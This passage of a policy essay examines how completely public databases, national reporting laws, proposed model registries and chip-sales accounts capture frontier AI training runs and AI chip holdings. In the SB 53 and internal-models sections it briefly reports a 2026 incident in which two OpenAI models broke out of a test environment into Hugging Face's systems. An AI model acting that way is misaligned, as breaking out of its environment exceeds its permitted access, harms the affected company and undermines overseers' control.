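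*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces a decline in disclosure across OpenAI's models. The company described GPT-3 in a long research paper. Its technical report for GPT-4 left out the architecture and training compute, and its information on GPT-5 is scattered across system cards (safety and capability summaries), launch posts and product pages. Stanford HAI found the same pattern across the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of data or the training time for several of their largest models, and developers of recent American models have not directly reported compute figures.

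The most systematic measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reported a mean score of 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Training compute was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The news site Aigazine listed the scores of individual companies, and adding back the falls that Wan and colleagues reported gives those for 2024:

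| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |

Among the companies scored for the first time, DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14. IBM's 95 was the highest score in the Index's history, so a company can answer nearly all the questions if it wants to.

Companies' behaviour changed less between 2024 and 2025 than the fall in scores suggests, because the researchers made the test harder. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. The score also covers everything from training data to user complaints, so it is little guide to compute in particular. On the 34 questions about the resources that go into a model, which include compute, Mistral scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three. However, nine of the 13 companies named their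 compute provider, which identifies a second party with records of the run.

The clearest case of a company withdrawing information is AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer. In 2024 it disclosed 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP for its flagship model, but a year later it gave no figure for the successor, even though the company had the third-highest score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The Index also records that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Asking companies for the number had worked quite well while they were willing to answer, and several revealed their training compute for the first time in their 2024 reports.

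Even companies that let anyone download their models rarely disclose their training compute in full. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 such releases from 17 model families against 24 of the Index's questions. Only two gave a full account of the compute used in the final training run. Between consecutive releases in the same family, a compute disclosure appeared six times and disappeared ten times. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, reviewed 39 models and found that their documentation covered, on average, 97% of the requested information about architecture but 11.5% of that about compute and energy.

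Outsiders could still make a fair estimate of the training compute for most of these releases. Of the 41 releases, 37 stated the amount of training data, and anyone can count the parameters of a model they have downloaded and multiply the two numbers. Islam and Zaman also gave no credit for partial information, such as chip-hours without a method, which might still be enough for an estimate. The serious gap is among closed models, whose developers can withhold the parameters, the data and the chip-hours together. Most of the largest known runs produced closed models.

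### Why the database cannot measure its own gaps

The database includes a model only if somebody has documented it. Of its entries, 38% have a compute figure, but this share is not a coverage rate for all training runs, because undocumented runs are missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

This means the measured share can rise when developers disclose less. Suppose developers train 50 models above 10^25 FLOP in one year and announce 40, and outsiders can estimate the compute of 30. The database then has estimates for 30 of 40 models, or 75%. The next year, developers again train 50 models but announce only the 30 whose compute outsiders can estimate, so the measured share rises to 100%. The true share is 60% in both years, and the public knows about ten fewer models in the second.

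Epoch AI describes its list as "non-exhaustive", and Stanford HAI notes that it is not a census. Epoch AI also expects its counts to fall further short of the true total as the frontier moves past a threshold, because smaller models are less likely to be notable or publicly documented. For example, a run of 10^25 FLOP was exceptional in 2023 but may be so routine by 2028 that nobody writes about it.

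A second circularity is easier to miss. Epoch thinks several models exceed 10^25 FLOP partly because their developers had enough chips. That is reasonable, and for a model like GPT-4.1 there was little other evidence. But an analyst who later compares OpenAI's known runs with its known chips to look for unexplained computing would be comparing the chip estimate partly with itself.

The database can still help find gaps in a regulator's register. If it lists a model with a confident estimate above the threshold and the register omits that model, the register probably has a gap, and the regulator can ask the developer about it. Finding every model from Epoch's database in the register would show only that the regulator knows as much as the public does. With borderline models set aside, the count is best treated as a minimum for the true total, and any coverage calculated from it as a maximum.

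### Unreleased models and experiments

Epoch can list a model that the public can't use if someone has described it, but this leaves out models that developers never mention. Developers might not mention a model because the results were disappointing, because they use it only internally, or because it serves a single private customer.

Leading developers have enough compute for many such runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, and that one million would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once. The best-known developers also account for only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used just 10% to 15% of it at that date.

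The gap also appears in spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three developers spent on R&D compute with the cost of the runs that produced their released models. Those runs made up a minority of the spending, and the rest went to small-scale trials, synthetic data generation, basic research and models that were never released.

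| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies, had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the companies' final training runs by converting the training compute of each released model into chip-hours and multiplying by a rental price. They matched each spending period to the models released one quarter later, because developers pay for compute some months before a launch.

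These shares are rough estimates. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and its cost could be between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share would be 12.2%, but that is too low because the spending total still includes the research behind those models. Z.ai's spending figure covers only rented computing, not hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

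The figures are also in dollars, whereas compute thresholds are in operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because they involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the operations instead of 9.6%. Most of the computing would still be missing from any list of released models.

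This matters less for a coverage target than the percentages suggest, because a regulator counting runs above 10^25 FLOP can leave out small experiments, however many there are. But a large run could go unnoticed among them. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu used, a run the size of GPT-4 would cost about $47 million. That is roughly 1% of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024 on R&D compute other than final runs, and far too small to show up in a company's accounts.

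Denain and Wu think it likely that all three companies released their largest models of 2025, or that any private versions were only slightly retrained copies of public ones. That seems a fair guess for companies that make money by selling access to their best models. It is a weaker guess for a developer with a reason to keep a model private, such as one working for a military customer, and public records would not show whether a developer had done so.

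Serving users takes up much of the remaining compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving its products in 2025. If final runs were still about a tenth of R&D spending, they used about 5% of the company's compute that year. A public list of every model OpenAI released could therefore leave about 95% of its compute unaccounted for.

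## Counting training runs reported to governments

Governments can legally require developers to report their large training runs, including those they never announce. This could fill the largest gap in the public databases, because developers know the size of every run they carry out. So far, only the European Union requires anything close to a declaration of each large model, and outsiders do not know how many declarations it has received. American state laws mostly require safety documents, incident reports and company registrations, which do not directly show how many training runs took place.

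### The American order of 2023

Executive Order 14110 would have come closest to a register of training runs. It covered companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training activities, who held the model's parameters, how those parameters were protected, and the results of their safety tests.

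In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on the runs they planned for the next six months. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule. The department had collected some reports by then, but it does not seem to have published a count.

The order is no longer in force, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high compute thresholds in later American bills to the order's threshold. The advance notice requirement, which was the part most useful for counting runs, did not survive.

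### The European notifications

In the EU, the duty to report falls on the provider, the company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 52* (text as amended to July 2026) requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification must include enough information to show that the model meets the threshold.

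The same article obliges the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. There appears to be no public list or count of notifications so far. Without that count, outsiders cannot calculate the share of large models that the EU has on file. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a spokesman called the Act "fully enforced", but that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

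Even a complete list would differ from a list of runs above 10^25 FLOP. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and if the Commission agrees, the model stays off the list. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk. Suppose 50 models exceed the threshold, four providers each win an exemption for one model, and the Commission designates six smaller models. The list then has 52 entries, and dividing 52 by 50 gives a coverage of 104%, even though four of the large models are missing. Calculating coverage would require the number of notifications instead.

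The count may also omit older models. According to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a summary from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. Epoch AI's 33 models above 10^25 FLOP predate the 2025 cutoff. If all of them were on sale in Europe, and the median forecast of 77 models by the end of 2026 is right, the Commission could have notifications for only 44 of 77 models, or 57%, even if every provider complied with the law. Some providers have presumably notified early, so the true figure should be higher.

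### The first information requests

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It also opened a complaints channel for the public and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reads the requests as a sign that the Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models count as general-purpose and as a systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their safety duties. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed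 the requests on 29 August. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and notes that the Commission did not publish the full list. A wrong, incomplete or misleading answer can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The requests could reveal models that a known provider had failed to notify the Office about, but they are much less likely to reveal a provider the Office had never heard of. The number of recipients does not help with counting runs either, because one company may have ten models above the threshold and another none.

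Outsiders can roughly measure compliance with a related duty. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on, and the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* gives a threshold of only 10^23 FLOP for such models. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, searched for these summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the lab found 39 and judged that another 20 models should have had one. That gives coverage of 39 ÷ 59, or 66%. The total is preliminary and leaves out models whose deadline is in 2027, but no one can calculate even this much for the notifications. Unlike the notifications, the summaries are public, so an outsider can notice when one is missing.

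### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. According to the National Law Review, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. But it does not have to notify anyone when it starts such a run. Its main duty is to publish a transparency report on its website when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

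Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* directs reports of critical safety incidents, and periodic summaries of the risks from using models internally, to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. To count runs, an official would have to collect the transparency reports from companies' websites. The resulting list would include only deployed models, omitting every abandoned run and every model that companies did not release.

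This follows from the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies powers to check those disclosures. That approach can produce good information about the models it covers without producing a total.

New York's RAISE Act creates a register of companies rather than training runs, so the number of entries won't show how many large runs have taken place. Eight registered companies might have carried out eight large runs between them, or eighty. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large frontier developers ahead of the law's start on 1 January 2027. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

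Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor with access to training records could check whether the developer had left out a model, if the audit's terms allow it. 虎嗅网 notes that the Illinois law lists development itself as a trigger, though its main disclosures are not required until deployment.

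Under a similar draft federal bill, described in DLA Piper's *US Federal*, frontier developers would publish transparency reports and send incident reports to a federal AI standards centre, and the largest developers would hire licensed organisations to audit them. These provisions would also produce documents about models, but someone else would have to count the training runs.

### China and South Korea

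China publishes a count of generative AI services rather than training runs. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the filings and reported 302 services by the end of 2024. The requirement depends on what the service does and who can use it, so the count can include small chatbots and omit huge models used only in laboratories. Several filed services can also use a model from the same training run.

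South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the American approach. Its implementing decree uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, together with other criteria, to decide which developers must assess and reduce risks and submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry does not appear to publish how many models are covered.

| Regime | Compute threshold | Event that triggers a report | What a count of reports would measure |
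|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26 | Developing or planning a model | Runs, including planned ones |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Meeting the threshold, or knowing the model will | Models for the European market |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Deploying a model | Deployed models |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Being a large frontier developer | Companies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's | Mainly deploying a model | Deployed models |
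| China | None | Offering a service to the public | Services |
| South Korea | 10^26, with other criteria | Completing safety measures | Models under safety duties |

These counts cannot meaningfully be added together, because a single model could appear as a notification in Brussels, a web page in California and three filed services in China, and its developer could also be counted in New York.

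### Most Claude models fall below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company uses to train its Claude models. He said that most of the models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported the post the next day. The figure covers later training stages such as reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to a follow-up relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

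The statement implies that a threshold of 10^26 would exclude most of a leading developer's new models, even if developers complied perfectly with SB 53 and published a transparency report for every model it covers. The coverage figure would still be 100%, because both the total and the register leave out models below the threshold.

It also weakens Erben and colleagues' case for raising the European threshold to 10^26. At that level, the EU would also have stopped presuming that most of 2026's Claude models pose a systemic risk, and the Commission would have had to designate any that it still wanted to classify that way. The Commission describes the threshold on its page as "currently under review".

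Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models. In a reply to backslashN, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov pointed out that this wording allows the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov, an informed outsider, had previously guessed that the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks the pre-training compute may have been about a quarter of that. Epoch AI's list also puts the original Claude Opus 4 above 10^26, but as a speculative estimate, which now looks more doubtful.

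McCandlish concludes more broadly that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people had expected. Many recent gains came from better algorithms, and progress could speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish still thinks compute is essential to AI development, but wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of individual runs.

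Whether monitoring large clusters can control dangerous models depends on how much compute those models need. backslashN worried that clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough. Nesov answered that this depends on which models are dangerous. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, as Nesov supposes, and newer methods reduce that threefold, a comparable model still needs 10^26. Both numbers are guesses, but they show how a threshold can be too high to cover this year's typical release and about right for the most capable model, at least until the methods improve again.

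### Anthropic's proposal and its limits

Anthropic (2026) had already proposed a lower threshold in a policy framework published that June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The framework adds that a capability threshold may become necessary as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

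McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic cannot see its competitors' records, so this is a guess, and it reflects well on the company. But companies rarely ask for rules they expect to burden them more than most of their competitors, which gives the proposal some credibility.

Because the proposal covers only companies above a certain size, its reports could miss training runs above 10^25 FLOP even if every covered developer complied. For example, a start-up with $100 million of revenue and $400 million of research spending could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and not have to report it. The reports also would not give the public the figures needed to check coverage. Anthropic wants independent evaluators to review developers' risk reports, but would forbid the evaluators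 to disclose confidential details such as a model's size or cost.

McCandlish also argues that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident because of the reliance on compute. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that, according to the state, the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The state may not have meant a compute threshold. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and Anthropic would keep that condition. So a lower compute threshold alone might not have made the incident reportable.

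Alternatives to compute have their own problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories use pretraining loss to set common limits on how far they advance. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so a lower loss means a stronger model. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan values loss as a research tool but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, when models learn skills such as writing code. A register based on loss would therefore miss a model that gained its most worrying abilities in that second stage.

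California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that a model will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is simple and lets developers know in advance whether a model will be covered, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it. Capability tests are easier to verify because an independent tester can repeat them, but they are more complicated and can't be run until the model exists. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed none as filed.

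### Later training and distillation

SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model can therefore cross the law's threshold of 10^26 operations even though no single run reached it. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning before releasing it. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the law does not cover the model. If the developer trains it with another 2 × 10^25 six months later, the new version reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and is covered. Epoch AI, which counts only new training runs, would still have a single entry. A coverage figure that divided California's list by Epoch's would therefore compare models counted by cumulative training with new training runs.

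A company other than the original developer may do the later training. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A company that used slightly less could change the model considerably without becoming a provider.

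The count also depends on arithmetic precision. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" and gives 8-bit and 16-bit operations the same weight. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits, so a developer using the same chips for the same time would perform 6 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits but about 1.2 × 10^26 at 8 bits, which would put the run over the threshold.

Distillation is harder for a threshold to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the compute. Take a teacher with 500 billion parameters, trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training about six, so a student with 50 billion parameters that learns from a trillion generated tokens requires:

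- 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to generate the text
- 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP to train the student

The sum is 1.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, about an eighth of the European threshold. The student stays below it even under the EU's broader definition, which counts the generation of synthetic data. Only counting the teacher's own training would put the student over the threshold, and that would also cover a great many harmless small models.

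New York's legislature took a narrower approach in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, training the student in the example would cost about $420,000 and generating its training text about $1.4 million. The total of about $1.8 million is well under the threshold, so that rule would not have covered the student either.

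A register could at least list, for each model, the other models whose outputs the developer used in training. A regulator could then find the models known to have been trained on a dangerous model's outputs, without registering every small model. This depends on developers disclosing which models they used, and a company that copied a competitor's model without permission has an obvious reason not to.

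### Models that stay inside the company

The EU's rules depend on a developer placing a model on the market. According to 虎嗅网, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, a provider is someone who places a model on the market, and placing on the market means making a model available in the EU for the first time. A developer that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP and uses it only in its own laboratory may therefore not have to report it.

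The two-week deadline still begins when the model meets the threshold, or when the provider knows it will, which can be long before release. So the duty applies during training to models the developer means to sell, and perhaps never to those it means to keep in-house. The developer's intention is hard for a regulator to check and can change. A "research" model may become a product a year after training, and only then would the run appear in the count.

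The Hugging Face incident exposed this gap. 虎嗅网 describes the model involved as built for internal research, with no plan for release. The Commission could perhaps designate such a model as a systemic risk, but whether the provider's duties apply before release is open to interpretation. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. Press reports suggest that the Commission may soon treat some internal models as covered.

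California may go further. In November 2026, the state published recommendations for independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, with power to order a shutdown in an emergency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors. Testers working with a developer during training would have to know that the run exists, so if the legislature adopts the recommendations, California could learn about runs while they are still under way, as the federal order of 2023 intended.

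### The proposal for national registries

A simpler option is to require registration for its own sake. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and Hadfield, 2024) proposes that each country keep a registry of its frontier models, recording their architecture and size and the compute and data used to train them. The paper compares this with the registries governments already keep for other high-impact industries. Gillian Hadfield later advised on the California recommendations.

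The proposal would enforce registration mainly by requiring other businesses to use only registered models, with fines as a backup. This is clever because a developer's customers would have to check that its models are registered. But the requirement would not affect models without customers, which existing laws already tend to miss.

Reporting a training run to such a registry should take little work. Developers usually have a good estimate of a large run's compute before it starts, so they could report the expected total, the dates and the place of training in an afternoon. Opponents can point to the burden on developers, especially small firms and researchers, but most of the expense comes from the testing and documentation that laws require for registered runs. A government that wanted good coverage could register every run above a low threshold and impose the expensive requirements on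 only a few.

Commercial secrecy is a more serious problem. Competitors can infer something about a company's methods and costs from its training compute, and McCandlish acknowledged that revealing even a rough bound has a competitive downside. But developers can report the figure to a regulator without disclosing it to each other. The regulator could then publish only the number of runs in each size band and the share it had verified. If a band contained only two or three runs, a well-informed competitor might still work out whose they were, so the top band would sometimes have to be very wide.

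That kind of secrecy doesn't protect against spies, who may find a confidential government file more attractive than a public one. The best protection is to collect less. A registry can leave out the parameters and the code, and for counting runs it can also leave out the architecture, which McKernon and colleagues would include. Checking runs against chip records does require their locations, which are also useful to an attacker. This risk can't be avoided entirely, though the sites of the largest data centres are seldom secret.

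None of these replies shows that a registry would be complete. A developer can avoid registering by keeping each run just below the threshold, splitting the work across several runs or companies, describing a product as research, or training somewhere with no such rule. Definitions that count later training and related companies' work together make some of these methods harder to use. They cannot help if the developer reports false figures, because the regulator gets its figures from the developer.

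Lying would be riskier for developers if the companies that supply their compute also had to report large runs. California's earlier bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on both groups, according to CSIS. SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers, so neither law requires cloud companies to report a customer's large run, even when their own billing records show it.

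## Building an account of the world's AI chips

A developer can leave a training run out of a register, but every run needs chips, and their production and sale leave commercial records. Customs officers also usually record the chips' value at the border. Outsiders can use these records to estimate how many AI chips exist, a total that a chip registry needs before it can report what share it covers.

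### The balance equation

Every chip that a factory has made and nobody has scrapped must be somewhere:

chips made − chips retired or destroyed = chips held by known owners + chips unaccounted for

A country's account also has to include trade:

chips made there + imports − exports − chips retired or destroyed = chips held by known owners + chips unaccounted for

The unit can be chips or H100e, provided it is the same throughout. A regulator most wants to know the last term, but nobody can measure it directly. It is what remains after subtracting the known holdings, so every error in the other terms carries over into it. Suppose a trading hub imports 500,000 chips and re-exports 400,000, but its customs service misses 5% of the exports. The account then shows 120,000 chips in the country instead of 100,000. If owners have declared 95,000, true coverage is 95%, but the regulator would report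 79% and start looking for 25,000 missing chips, 20,000 of which had already left the country.

Retirements currently have little effect on estimates of total computing capacity. AI chips probably last three to six years, and Epoch AI doesn't model their retirement. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips more than three years old make up 1 ÷ 3.3^3, or about 3%, of all capacity ever sold, so the total would barely change even if their owners had scrapped them all. Retirements have more effect on a count of chips, because old chips are slower and so make up a larger share of the count than of capacity. They will also matter more if growth slows.

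"Chips made" is harder to measure, because the public figures are mostly for chips sold. At the end of 2025 Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales, which Epoch AI excludes from its totals. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, is unusual in publishing both numbers. In 2025 it made 127,673 chips of all kinds and sold 117,436, so about 8% of the year's output was still unsold. A registry that starts at the factory should include unsold chips.

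### Estimating sales

The best public estimate of the first term is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database of the main AI chips sold since 2022. It counts chips that their makers have delivered, whether or not anyone has installed them. For most chips and periods, the 90% interval spans about a factor of two, or 1.5 in either direction.

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by taking the company's reported quarterly computing revenue, splitting it between chip models using executives' remarks to investors, and dividing each part by an estimated price. The result depends heavily on that price. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue up to October 2025 to the Hopper generation (the H100 and its close successor, the H200), which works out to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

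Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is about 2% too low by number of chips but about 7% too low by computing capacity, because the shortfall is in Blackwell chips, which each have about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100.

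That is a good result, though not quite an independent test. You, Somala and Edelman (2025) explain in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* that they fixed a bug in the model, found that its estimate of Hopper chips now exceeded the number Nvidia had disclosed, and raised their price assumptions slightly to compensate. Huang's slide gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because Nvidia counts the two pieces of silicon inside each package as separate GPUs. A registry that took some entries from Nvidia's announcements and others from buyers' invoices could easily count the same hardware twice.

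Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch works from the revenue of its supplier, Broadcom. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. Custom chips made up about 65% of that, or $13 billion, of which Google probably accounted for about $12 billion. Epoch estimates the price of each TPU model from its production cost and Broadcom's profit margin, with median estimates ranging from $2,300 to $12,000. Because prices vary this much, the results depend heavily on the assumed mix of models. In January 2026, Epoch revised the mix to allow for faster switches to new models, which raised estimated TPU capacity by 36% but the estimated number of chips by only 5%.

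The worst known error concerns Trainium2, a chip that Amazon designs for its own data centres. In early January 2026, Epoch estimated that 2.5 million existed. A month later, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. You and colleagues had started from two huge Amazon sites, which they expected to hold a total of 1.3 million chips, and assumed that these were about half of all Trainium2 chips. They also mentioned a Morgan Stanley forecast of 1.1 to 1.4 million chips for 2025, based on TSMC's capacity for packaging (joining a chip to its memory). They thought this forecast looked too low, but it was close to the number Amazon disclosed.

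The Trainium2 estimate had been about 0.7 million H100e too high, and the old TPU estimate roughly a million too low. The two corrections largely cancelled out, so the world total alone gave little sign that two of its parts had been badly wrong.

Packaging supply can also be used to check sales estimates. If the chips in an estimate would need more packaging than exists, the estimate is too high. Epoch AI has estimated the supply of the three main components (silicon wafers, packaging and high-speed memory) and how much of each the chips in its sales data would use. It adjusts for changes in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories to account for chips that the two companies have made but not yet sold.

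The database doesn't cover the chips Meta designs itself, although Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of them. As of February 2026, it also left out Trainium3 for lack of information. These omissions make the total too low and any coverage figure calculated from it too high.

### Dividing the chips among owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* allocates the sales total to companies by who owns the chips rather than who uses them. Custom chips are easy to allocate because Google owned practically all TPUs up to the end of 2025 and Amazon owns its Trainiums. TPU ownership is already changing, however, as Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth for itself and may take 10% to 20% of the 2026 output.

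Nvidia's sales are harder to break down by customer. The company regularly tells investors that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, and analysts have estimated how much each one buys. Epoch AI combines these figures, checks them against the cloud companies' capital spending, and adjusts for bulk discounts. If the biggest buyers make up half the market and pay 10% less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 1.06 times as many chips as the average dollar.

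The evidence is better for CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. During 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of power, or 1,472 watts per chip. In 2025 it disclosed only its power, which reached 850 megawatts. Assuming CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, Epoch AI estimates it was running 497,000 chips, or 781,000 H100e, by the end of the year. A second method, which uses the ratio of computing capacity to power at a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, gives 734,000 H100e, 6% lower. The estimated fleet would have earned $4.9 billion in rental income, close to the $5.1 billion of revenue that CoreWeave reported.

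Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100e, or roughly 25% of the world's capacity, which implies a world total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together held 71% of the world's capacity by then, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

| World balance, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share |
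|---|---|---|
| Chips sold since 2022, with no deduction for retirements | 20.0 | 100% |
| Five largest owners | 14.2 | 71% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases and Chinese-made chips | 1.1 | 5–6% |
| CoreWeave, including chips in storage | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Tesla (September 2025) | 0.12 | 1% |
| Remainder | 3.2 | 16% |

Estimated coverage is therefore about 84%. It falls to 79% if an owner has to be a named company, because the Chinese row combines all buyers in the country. Most of the remainder probably belongs to smaller cloud companies and government-backed projects outside the US. These owners are publicly known, but nobody has added up their holdings. The remainder also includes chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates at about 3% of the world total.

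The table can't reveal a large hidden stock of chips, because it estimates most owners' holdings as a percentage of the sales total in its first row. If Nvidia had sold a million more chips than anyone thought, the estimates for its big customers would rise along with the total, and coverage would still come out at about 84%. Only figures from outside the account, such as CoreWeave's filings, Amazon's disclosure or a count of chips on the ground, can reveal a hidden stock.

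### China as a worked example

The same sources give enough detail to draw up a balance for China.

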